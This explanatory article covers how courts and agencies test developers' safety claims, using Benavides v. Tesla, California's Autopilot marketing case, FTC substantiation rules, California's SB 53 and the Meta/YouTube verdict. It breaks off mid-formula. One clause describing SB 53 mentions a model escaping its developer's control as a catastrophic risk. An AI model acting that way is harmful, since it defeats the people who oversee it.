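# Can courts and independent adjudicators test developers' safety claims?

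## How a safety claim comes before a court or tribunal

A safety claim is a developer's assertion, express or implied, about how safe a product is or how the developer manages its risks. A carmaker makes one when it advertises a car as able to drive itself, and a chatbot company arguably makes one when its app carries a "13+" rating in an app store. Only some doubts about such claims reach an adjudicator, meaning anyone with authority to decide a contested claim after hearing both sides. This can be a judge, a jury, an agency judge or an expert board. A finding is an adjudicator's formal conclusion on a disputed fact.

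Courts must wait for someone to bring them a controversy, and they decide only legal controversies, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Whether a system is safe is not in itself a legal controversy, but whether a defect in it injured someone is, and so is whether an advertisement misled buyers. The challenger therefore has to find a legal route that fits the complaint, and that route largely determines which question the adjudicator decides.

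### Five routes

The most familiar route is for an injured person to sue under tort law, the largely judge-made law that lets people seek compensation for harm caused by careless or dangerous conduct. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses that tort law is broad, because everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The injured person may also allege a design defect, which courts assess by comparing the product with what users expect or with a safer feasible design. These suits are only possible once someone has been harmed, and the harm must be of a kind the law covers. According to a defence-side analysis on the legal site Mondaq, a federal court in New York dismissed an addiction suit against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because New York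 law requires physical injury for product liability.

A state can sue under its consumer-protection law, which forbids deceiving buyers. Such a suit targets the safety claim itself, and the state generally does not have to produce an injured user. Eight US states sued OpenAI this way on October 14, 2026, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They asked for civil penalties and for injunctions, which are court orders, to bar OpenAI from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. Arizona objects to the message that ChatGPT is a "safe, youth appropriate tool", and its complaint cites the app's 13+ rating, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Florida had already filed what the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against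 OpenAI* calls the first such suit by a state, and Texas has also sued. The states' claims are all still allegations. OpenAI says in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* that it has worked with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards, and that standards should apply to the whole industry.

Government agencies can also bring enforcement cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, can investigate almost any company's conduct (FTC, 2025). It lists among its milestones a first action over unsubstantiated child-safety claims about AI. A California case shows such a proceeding from start to finish. In November 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading the public with the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative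 law judge, an official who hears cases brought by or before an agency, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and proposed a decision in November. The DMV then adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names for years, but that has no bearing on whether they were misleading. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla dropped the disputed marketing and avoided a 30-day suspension of sales.

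A licensing hearing takes place before the product operates. Anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and opponents can challenge the application in a contested hearing (American Nuclear Society, *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline*, 2026). An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears the challenge, but only if the opponents have standing (roughly, the licence would affect them) and raise at least one admissible contention, a specific objection that meets the NRC's rules. A rule proposed in March 2026 would split the rulings on standing and admissibility (the law firm Pillsbury, 2026). The NRC wants quicker hearings because past ones took much longer than the 12 to 18 months that a presidential order now sets for licensing decisions.

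The last route is a dispute over evidence rather than a lawsuit over the product. A prosecutor or a company offers a program's output as evidence, such as an accounting system's record of missing money or a DNA program's estimate of how strongly a sample points to a suspect. If the person it counts against argues that the program is unreliable, the developer's assurances about its accuracy come into dispute, even though the developer may not be a party to the case.

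### One dispute, from complaint to appeal

Suppose a carmaker's website says its driver-assistance system will "detect stationary vehicles". Ana Ruiz reads this, buys the car, switches the system on and hits a truck parked at the roadside. She is seriously injured and sues in federal court.

Ruiz and her crash are invented, but her case resembles a real one, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver, George McGee, reached for a phone he had dropped. The car struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, gives the facts at length.

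Ruiz begins by filing a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, it must describe her injury, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has jurisdiction and ask for a remedy. She alleges a design defect, a failure to warn, and a misrepresentation in the sentence on the website. The case could stop here for reasons unrelated to the car. She may have filed too late or in the wrong court, or signed a purchase contract that sends disputes to a private arbitrator.

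If she wants to sue on behalf of every buyer, a judge must also certify them as a class. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out class certification for California buyers who say Tesla misled them about its cars' self-driving hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs could not show that every member of the class had seen Tesla's statement about the hardware. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the suit continues without the class. Suing alone may not be worth the cost for a buyer who lost only the price of some software.

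The carmaker will probably answer Ruiz with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the law offers her no remedy even if everything she alleges is true. The judge decides alone from the written filings and hears no witnesses. OpenAI filed such a motion in November 2026 against suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Some attempts to end a case early are purely procedural. In April 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to throw out one death suit because of a parallel suit in state court, but the judge refused, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Surviving a motion to dismiss proves little about the product. In May 2025, a Florida court let design-defect and warning claims against the chatbot company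 Character Technologies proceed while leaving open whether a chatbot is a "product" at all. That case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can make the other hand over documents and data and give access to its systems, and can question witnesses under oath. Ruiz wants her car's sensor logs, the company's tests on parked vehicles and any emails about the website's wording. If the carmaker refuses, the judge decides what it must produce. The case can fail at this stage if the data no longer exists or Ruiz runs out of money. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* reports that in *Benavides*, Tesla maintained that it could not recover certain Autopilot data, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained it with a hacker's help.

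Before trial, the carmaker can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. In *Benavides*, Judge Beth Bloom's 98-page order ended the claim of negligent misrepresentation because Florida law requires that the plaintiff relied on the statement, and nothing showed that the two people beside the Tahoe had ever heard Tesla's statements. The claim that most directly challenged what Tesla had told the public therefore ended without a ruling on whether those statements were true. Ruiz, who read the website, is better placed to show reliance. The claims of design defect and failure to warn survived. Although McGee had never opened the owner's manual, a jury might conclude that Tesla had made its warnings too hard to find on a touchscreen. Stempel (2025) reported that, under the ruling, McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible,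 given his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

At about the same time, the judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the court may consider a piece of evidence at all, not how much weight it gets. Ruiz's case rests on an engineer who has read the logs and thinks the software discards stationary objects at high speed. If the judge excludes the engineer, Ruiz may have no way to prove a defect, and the case can end before the court tests the sentence on the website. Judge Bloom partly granted Tesla's request to exclude three of the plaintiffs' experts and partly granted the plaintiffs' request to exclude one of Tesla's.

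Few cases reach trial. US federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The share was 4.3% in 1990. The count covers nearly every sort of federal civil case and excludes state courts. A change of method makes the comparison with earlier years less exact, but the fall is far too large for that to matter much.

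At trial Ruiz carries the burden of proof, which means she must produce the evidence and loses if the matter stays unproved. The standard of proof, which is how strongly she must show a fact, is "more likely than not" in a civil case. The judge explains the law and a jury decides the facts, unless both sides give up their right to a jury and the judge decides everything. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, jurors in federal court must be unanimous unless the parties have accepted something less. A judge sitting alone gives reasons for the decision, while jurors usually just answer the questions on a form.

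Even a full trial can end without a decision on the safety claim. If the jury thinks that Ruiz was looking at her phone and would have crashed anyway, she loses without anyone deciding whether the system detects stationary vehicles. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, and the driver in that crash had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In *Benavides*, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and a further $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

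The loser can ask the trial judge to set the verdict aside and can then appeal. Appeal judges work from the trial record and hear no new witnesses. They mostly look for legal errors, and they leave a jury's findings alone if the evidence could reasonably support them. A legal error can undo a verdict even if nobody has shown that the jury got the facts wrong. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the *Benavides* verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that backs Tesla, filed a brief there in July and lists the appeal as pending, more than seven years after the crash.

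The two sides can settle at any point before the end. Typically the defendant pays, admits nothing and asks for confidentiality. If Ruiz settles, no one decides whether the system detected stationary vehicles, whether the sentence on the website was false, or whether the next injured driver has a good case. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the vast majority of viable tort claims end this way. Tesla settled Huang, an Autopilot death case, just before trial. After the *Benavides* verdict it settled at least four more Autopilot suits, by the count Jalopnik cites, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another that September. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial costs more than the claim is worth, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

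### What a test would require

Courts and tribunals may be able to test safety claims because they hear both sides, can compel evidence, and have to reach a conclusion. This argument depends on six premises. It might also extend to the safety cases that some researchers want from developers of advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If any of the six premises is false, one side may still win in court, but the ruling may reveal little about the safety claim.

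1. The claim is definite enough to be false. "Detects stationary vehicles" leaves open at what speed, in what light and how reliably. It also leaves open what follows from detection. The car in Key Largo did detect the parked Tahoe, and it neither alerted McGee to it nor braked.
2. The law fixes the burden and the standard of proof. Logs and test results will often point both ways, and the adjudicator needs a rule for who loses when they do.
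3. The challenger can examine the system. Ruiz cannot show that the software discards parked trucks if the only people who can run it work for the carmaker.
4. The adjudicator can screen expert evidence and understand it. Somebody without an engineering degree has to choose between two engineers, and has to keep out the one whose method is worthless.
5. The decision comes in time to matter. By the end of an appeal the carmaker may have replaced the software several times, and other drivers will have relied on the same sentence in the meantime.
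6. People believe the result for good reasons. A verdict might change minds because the evidence was strong and both sides had a fair chance to attack it. It might also change minds because the damages were enormous or the company was already unpopular, and then the public has learned little about the car.

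## What is being judged: a statement, a design or the care taken

Ana Ruiz can challenge the carmaker on three grounds. She can argue that the statement on its website, that the system will "detect stationary vehicles", is false or misleading. She can argue that the system's design is defective, whatever the website says. Or she can argue that the company was careless, for instance because it released the software without ever trying it on a parked truck. Each ground needs different evidence, and a developer can win on one and lose on another. People still tend to describe a win for someone like Ruiz on any of them as a ruling that the car was unsafe.

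Whether a company is honest about a product is a separate question from whether the product is safe, since a company can describe a dangerous product honestly or lie about one that is as safe as any of its rivals'. A company that employs good engineers and tests for months can still be liable for a defective design, because many design claims fall under strict liability, which means the maker's carefulness is no defence.

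Tesla lost in California over the name "Autopilot", and the state did not have to show that the feature had hurt anyone. In *Benavides*, which concerned the same feature, the claim about Tesla's statements failed before trial, but Tesla lost at trial over the design and the warnings.

### Which claims can be proved false

A measurable performance claim is the easiest to test. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla had posted a report on its website before the Key Largo crash that purported to show cars using Autopilot were far safer than cars without it. The plaintiffs said the report in no way represented the true accident rates. Someone with the crash data could settle the dispute, but they would have to account for people using Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

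Claims about process, such as "we monitor our systems for misuse", describe what the company does, not how the product performs, so whether they are true doesn't depend on whether the product has harmed anyone. Logs, staffing records and employees' testimony would show whether they are true, but outsiders seldom see these before a lawsuit. The wording is also vague. "We monitor" is literally true of a company where one person reads a handful of conversations a week, so the parties end up arguing about what an ordinary reader would take the phrase to mean.

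Predictions are harder to challenge. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a 2017 TED talk that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. That prediction was wrong, but a forecast is not a false statement merely because it fails. The challenger usually has to show that the speaker did not believe it or had no basis for it, or that it contained a claim about the present. For example, "This car will drive itself after a software update" implies that the car already has the hardware it needs, which an engineer can check now.

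Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, generally cannot be proved false. No test result would contradict a chatbot company's claim that it "puts safety first", and courts assume that sensible buyers discount such talk. This gives developers a reason to call a product "responsible" rather than publish an error rate that could be proved false. Context can make a vague word more specific, though, as when "safe" appears beside an age rating instead of in a slogan.

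Under a policy set out in 1984, the FTC, a US regulator, requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so it does not always have to prove that a claim is false. If the advertisement mentions a level of support ("tests prove"), the seller must have at least that much. Otherwise the agency decides how much evidence is needed by considering the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefit to buyers if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. A company that guesses correctly has still broken the rule. A violation therefore shows that the company lacked the required evidence when it made the claim, but not necessarily that the claim was false.

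The FTC applied the rule to AI in its case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC's complaint, announced in April 2025, said that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The complaint also said that Workado had built the tool to classify only academic writing but told customers it had used a wider range of material. A detector can do well on student essays and badly on blog posts, so sellers need to say what kind of text an accuracy figure covers. Workado settled, and the order, final that August, bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence. No judge heard both sides on the 53% figure, so it remains an allegation.

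California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is more specific. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A materially false or misleading claim about process is therefore punishable even if no user was injured and no buyer was misled.

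The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a court could rule for a developer without deciding whether its statement was true. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue, so a court's finding against the developer would probably matter more than the fine. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

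### Tesla's names for its software

California's case against Tesla shows how much can depend on what readers take a name to mean. Tesla first tried to end the case without a full hearing, arguing that many disclosures told drivers to supervise the features and that "capability" meant the cars could drive themselves after future updates. In June 2024 administrative law judge Juliet Cox let the case continue so that the DMV could present its evidence, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. Tesla also said that the DMV was violating its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

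According to *FSD false advertising case* by Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla, the evidence at the July 2025 hearing included Tesla's marketing, and surveys of what people who saw it thought the cars could do. The judge treated the two names differently. She did not think "Autopilot" was "unambiguously false", since an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot. But she thought Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead, because a reasonable person could conclude that a car on Autopilot does not need their constant attention.

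The judge was harsher about the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. She wrote that a reasonable consumer probably would believe that a car with this feature could travel safely without a driver's undivided attention. The Daily Dot quotes her as calling this belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

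Tesla's website said that the system "is designed to be able to conduct" trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla argued that this was a statement of what it intended to achieve, but the judge rejected the argument because the statement was in the present tense. A developer who wants the protection that the law gives to predictions therefore has to write them as predictions.

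The judge proposed suspending Tesla's California manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, which Tesla called "draconian". She saw no reason to expect Tesla to stop without a suspension, but she ordered no refunds because nobody had calculated buyers' losses. The California DMV softened the penalty in December 2025. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so the Fremont factory would not have to close, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or face suspension of its dealer licence.

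Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then satisfied the regulator by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). In January Tesla had gone further than the order required and stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek pointed out that this also steered owners towards Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla was moving to a $99 monthly subscription.

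Tesla complied but did not accept the finding. On February 13 it asked a California court to reverse the DMV's order, calling it "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", and it wants to use the old names again. Tesla says nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). This is a reasonable point about careful buyers, but the DMV objected to the impression the marketing gave, and a correction further down the page does not always change the impression left by a headline.

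The DMV charged Tesla with misleading advertising, so the judge did not need to decide how often Autopilot crashes or whether Tesla could have built it better. The DMV did argue, however, that the marketing led drivers to rely too much on the technology.

### Two tests for a design and one for care

American courts mostly use two tests for a design defect, and Florida, where the Key Largo crash happened, allows either or both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product does not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The test covers the intended use and any other use the maker could reasonably foresee, which can include misuse. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without that design.

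The two tests can lead to different results. Consumers may expect very little of a product everyone knows is dangerous, even though a cheap guard would prevent most of the injuries. They may also expect more than any engineer can deliver, especially if the advertising encouraged them. Neither test requires perfection. Florida's courts say that a maker need not design a product that cannot hurt anyone, or choose the safest possible design.

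Negligence concerns conduct, specifically whether the company did what a reasonably careful company would have done with what it knew or should have known. The best-known numerical version of this test is the Hand formula, from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man who should have been on board was away. Under the formula, a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

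Suppose that a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road costs $150 per car. Without it, the carmaker expects 4 extra serious crashes for every 100,000 cars over their lifetime, each doing $5 million of harm. P is then 0.00004, and PL is $200 per car. The camera costs less than the harm it would prevent, so leaving it out is careless. The answer changes easily:

| Assumption | B per car | PL per car | Careless to leave it out? |
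|---|---|---|---|
| 4 extra crashes per 100,000 cars | $150 | $200 | Yes |
| 2 extra crashes per 100,000 cars | $150 | $100 | No |
| 4 extra crashes, but the camera's false alarms cause $60 of harm per car | $210 | $200 | No |

Jurors rarely do this calculation. The judge usually just tells them to decide what a reasonable person or company would have done. The formula still helps show where the two sides disagree, which is mostly over P, and the developer normally has the best data on P. The risk-utility test also weighs costs against risks. However, a company can defend itself in a negligence case by showing that its conduct was reasonable, while in a strict-liability case the design passes or fails regardless of the company's conduct.

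### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* brought their design and warning claims under strict liability, so the jurors had to judge the car and what Tesla told drivers about it. They considered how careful Tesla had been mainly when deciding on punitive damages.

Much of the evidence was about where and how Tesla let people use Autopilot. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. Yet drivers could switch on the software on two-lane county roads such as the one where George McGee crashed. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

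The plaintiffs' experts said that this design made drivers complacent. One of them, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed independently. Judge Beth Bloom let the design claim go to the jury because the experts had pointed to defects in where Autopilot would operate and how it checked on the driver, and those defects did not depend on which of these had happened.

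Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator and was doing 62 miles per hour, although Autopilot's cruise control would have held the car to 45 on that road. About a minute before the impact, the dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. He admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. The jury evidently gave these strong facts weight, since it put most of the blame on McGee, but the law allows an injury to have more than one cause.

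The plaintiffs also alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that something had gone wrong in making this particular car. A flaw in every copy of the software would instead be a design defect. The plaintiffs had no evidence that the car's software differed from what Tesla intended, but they argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. Judge Bloom called the argument "specious" and dismissed the claim.

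Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. Judge Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. In Tesla's own surveys, a significant number of consumers thought the name meant that the car could drive itself. She also held that the messages on the car's screen were not clearly adequate warnings. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not say that they might die or kill someone if they didn't.

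Tesla's public statements were therefore still relevant to the design claim after the misrepresentation claim had failed. They could help show what an ordinary buyer would expect of the car and which of its dangers would be obvious.

It is hard to say how much the name "Autopilot" mattered. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that other carmakers use terms like "driver assist" and "copilot" to keep drivers from relying too much on the technology (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). But McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot", and he still relied on it too much.

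The $42.6 million Tesla was to pay in compensation was its 33% share of about $129 million. Insurance Journal reported that Naibel Benavides Leon's estate was to get $19.5 million of Tesla's share and Dillon Angulo $23.1 million. The other $200 million was in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Under Florida law, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In a case about a car's design, the courts describe this as a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The plaintiffs pointed out that after a fatal crash in 2016, federal crash investigators had recommended that Tesla confine systems such as Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. One of the plaintiffs' experts said Tesla had the technology to do this. A Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive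 damages in *Banner*, another Autopilot case, calling the system "state-of-the-art". Judge Bloom said the *Banner* court had seen no evidence of what Tesla knew about the dangers, or that it could have fixed them.

After the verdict, Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame, that the car was not defective, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also said the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury with irrelevant evidence that Tesla had hidden or lost crash data. Tesla said its failure to produce the data earlier had been a mistake. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict and noted that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

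The fullest public argument for Tesla in its appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several industry groups signed. It lists three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber says that none was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. The jurors heard the case in 2025, when they knew of six more years of progress in the technology.

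The warning about hindsight is fair, and it would apply even more to AI products, which change much faster than cars. But a technology can be feasible before it is common practice, and the risk-utility test concerns whether an alternative was reasonable, not whether rivals had adopted it. The plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot by location. The case for automatic braking outside the lane looks weaker. The Chamber says it would have made cars brake for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind, which is the kind of drawback in the last row of the table above.

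The Chamber also says that no ordinary consumer in 2019 expected a car to have these three features, but it seems to me to be answering a different question.

Florida's test depends on how safely consumers expect the car to perform, and few of them have any view on which components that requires. A buyer who has never heard of location-based blocking may still expect a car on Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

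The Chamber's broadest complaint is that the verdict works as an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs said that a car with Autopilot needs the three features, not that every car does, so Tesla might have been better off leaving Autopilot out. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Who is right depends partly on whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes through inattention. The jury did not have to decide that, because a feature can save lives overall and still have a defect that a reasonable change would have removed.

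The punitive award may be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber says that only Tesla's share of the compensation counts, which would lower the limit to $127.7 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also brought the first state suit against OpenAI.

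The victims' side told the appeals court in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had a false idea of its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Instagram and YouTube in Los Angeles

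In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for serious harm to the mental health of a young woman who had begun using the platforms as a minor. Her lawyers blamed features that the companies had built, such as beauty filters and infinite scroll, which loads new material endlessly, rather than the posts and videos she saw. Harrison Dupré (2026), the source of this account, writes in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that the jurors decided the platforms were defective products. However, the Los Angeles court had dismissed the product-liability claims in this group of cases in 2023 and let negligence claims continue, so the verdict was about the care the companies took over their designs and warnings.

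The plaintiff's lawyers had a legal reason to focus on design. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects internet companies from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. The First Amendment protects a platform's editorial choices about what to show. After the trial, Meta and YouTube argued that both barred the case, and asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

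The judge refused on June 9. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", in a passage that Mondaq quotes. She had repeatedly told jurors not to hold the companies liable for anything that Section 230 protects. On free speech, she said the Supreme Court's 2024 decision protecting platforms' editorial judgments had not dealt with harm from design features. Meta said the plaintiffs were trying to get around both protections and that it expected to win on appeal. Both companies have defended the safety of their platforms.

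Design and content are harder to separate than the ruling suggests. Infinite scroll through an empty feed would not hurt anyone, so some of the harm must depend on what the feed contains. But the same videos might do much less damage if the app stopped after twenty minutes, and the company, not its users, decided that it wouldn't. An appeals court could accept both points and still have to decide which one matters under Section 230. Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 leaves that question open.

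Chatbot companies may find it harder to use Meta's defence. Mondaq's analysis points out that Section 230 covers information from someone else, while a chatbot generates its own answers. A company could reply that the answers derive from other people's writing in the training data, but that is difficult to argue when the model produces new text. The First Amendment is likely to matter more, though courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is, a plaintiff will have to separate what the chatbot said from how the company designed it. That is harder than with an app that only displays other people's posts, because users encounter a design choice such as making the chatbot warm and agreeable only through its words.

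## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

Whether Ana Ruiz bases her case on the website, the design or the company's carelessness, the evidence may leave the adjudicator unsure. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge cannot refuse to rule because a case is unclear. In such a case, the burden and standard of proof determine who loses. In disputes about rare failures of complex software, they can matter more than any test result.

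### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two obligations. The burden of production is the obligation to present some evidence. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince the adjudicator, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Ruiz starts with both burdens. If she has no logs and no engineer to testify, the judge can end her case before a jury hears it. If she has enough evidence for a reasonable jury to believe her, the carmaker will probably want to answer with its own evidence, but she still has to persuade the jurors.

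A case about sick workers shows how much the burden of persuasion can matter. The US Department of Labor used to decide some benefit claims under a "true doubt" rule, which meant that the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. An agency judge relied on the rule to find that Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, was totally disabled by black lung disease. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Federal law puts the burden of proof in agency hearings on whoever wants the order, unless a statute says otherwise, and the Court held that this means the burden of persuasion. Ondecko therefore lost his award, even though nobody had shown that he was healthy.

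The same default would apply to a federal hearing about AI, so the burden of proof would fall on the agency if it wanted an order against a developer, and on the developer if it wanted the agency's permission.

### Three standards of proof

The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing evidence", which Florida requires for punitive damages, falls between the two. Courts rarely attach numbers to these standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, scholars have suggested a probability above 0.5 for the civil standard, about 0.75 to 0.8 for the intermediate one and perhaps 0.95 for the criminal one.

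Two adjudicators can therefore reach opposite results on the same facts without either being wrong. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, and the victims' families later won a civil suit against him over the same killings. A developer that avoids a criminal conviction over a dangerous product may still be liable for the injuries the product caused.

American courts seldom depart from the civil standard. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously said that courts do so mainly when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or when the government takes unusually drastic action against an individual, such as removing citizenship. The employer in that case had to prove that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay. The staff wanted it to meet the higher standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence, but the Court refused. A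 developer's control over its logs and models is therefore unlikely to persuade a federal court to raise the standard, though Congress could do so.

A high probability is not always enough either. In a well-known puzzle, a bus hits a colour-blind woman, who cannot tell which company it belongs to. One company owns 80% of the town's buses, so it is 80% likely that its bus hit her, yet most people think she should not win on that figure alone. Likewise, a court would still want evidence about Ruiz's crash even if software faults caused 60% of the crashes in cars like hers. Some scholars say a verdict needs reasonably complete evidence as well as a high probability, and the logs from Ruiz's car are obvious evidence to ask for.

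### What each kind of mistake costs

The choice of standard of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a system is unsafe. Let C1 be the harm from condemning a safe system, and C2 the harm from clearing an unsafe one.

If the adjudicator condemns the system, there is a probability of 1 − p that this is a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If the adjudicator clears it, the expected cost is p × C2. Condemning it is the better choice when

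p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to p > C1/(C1 + C2).

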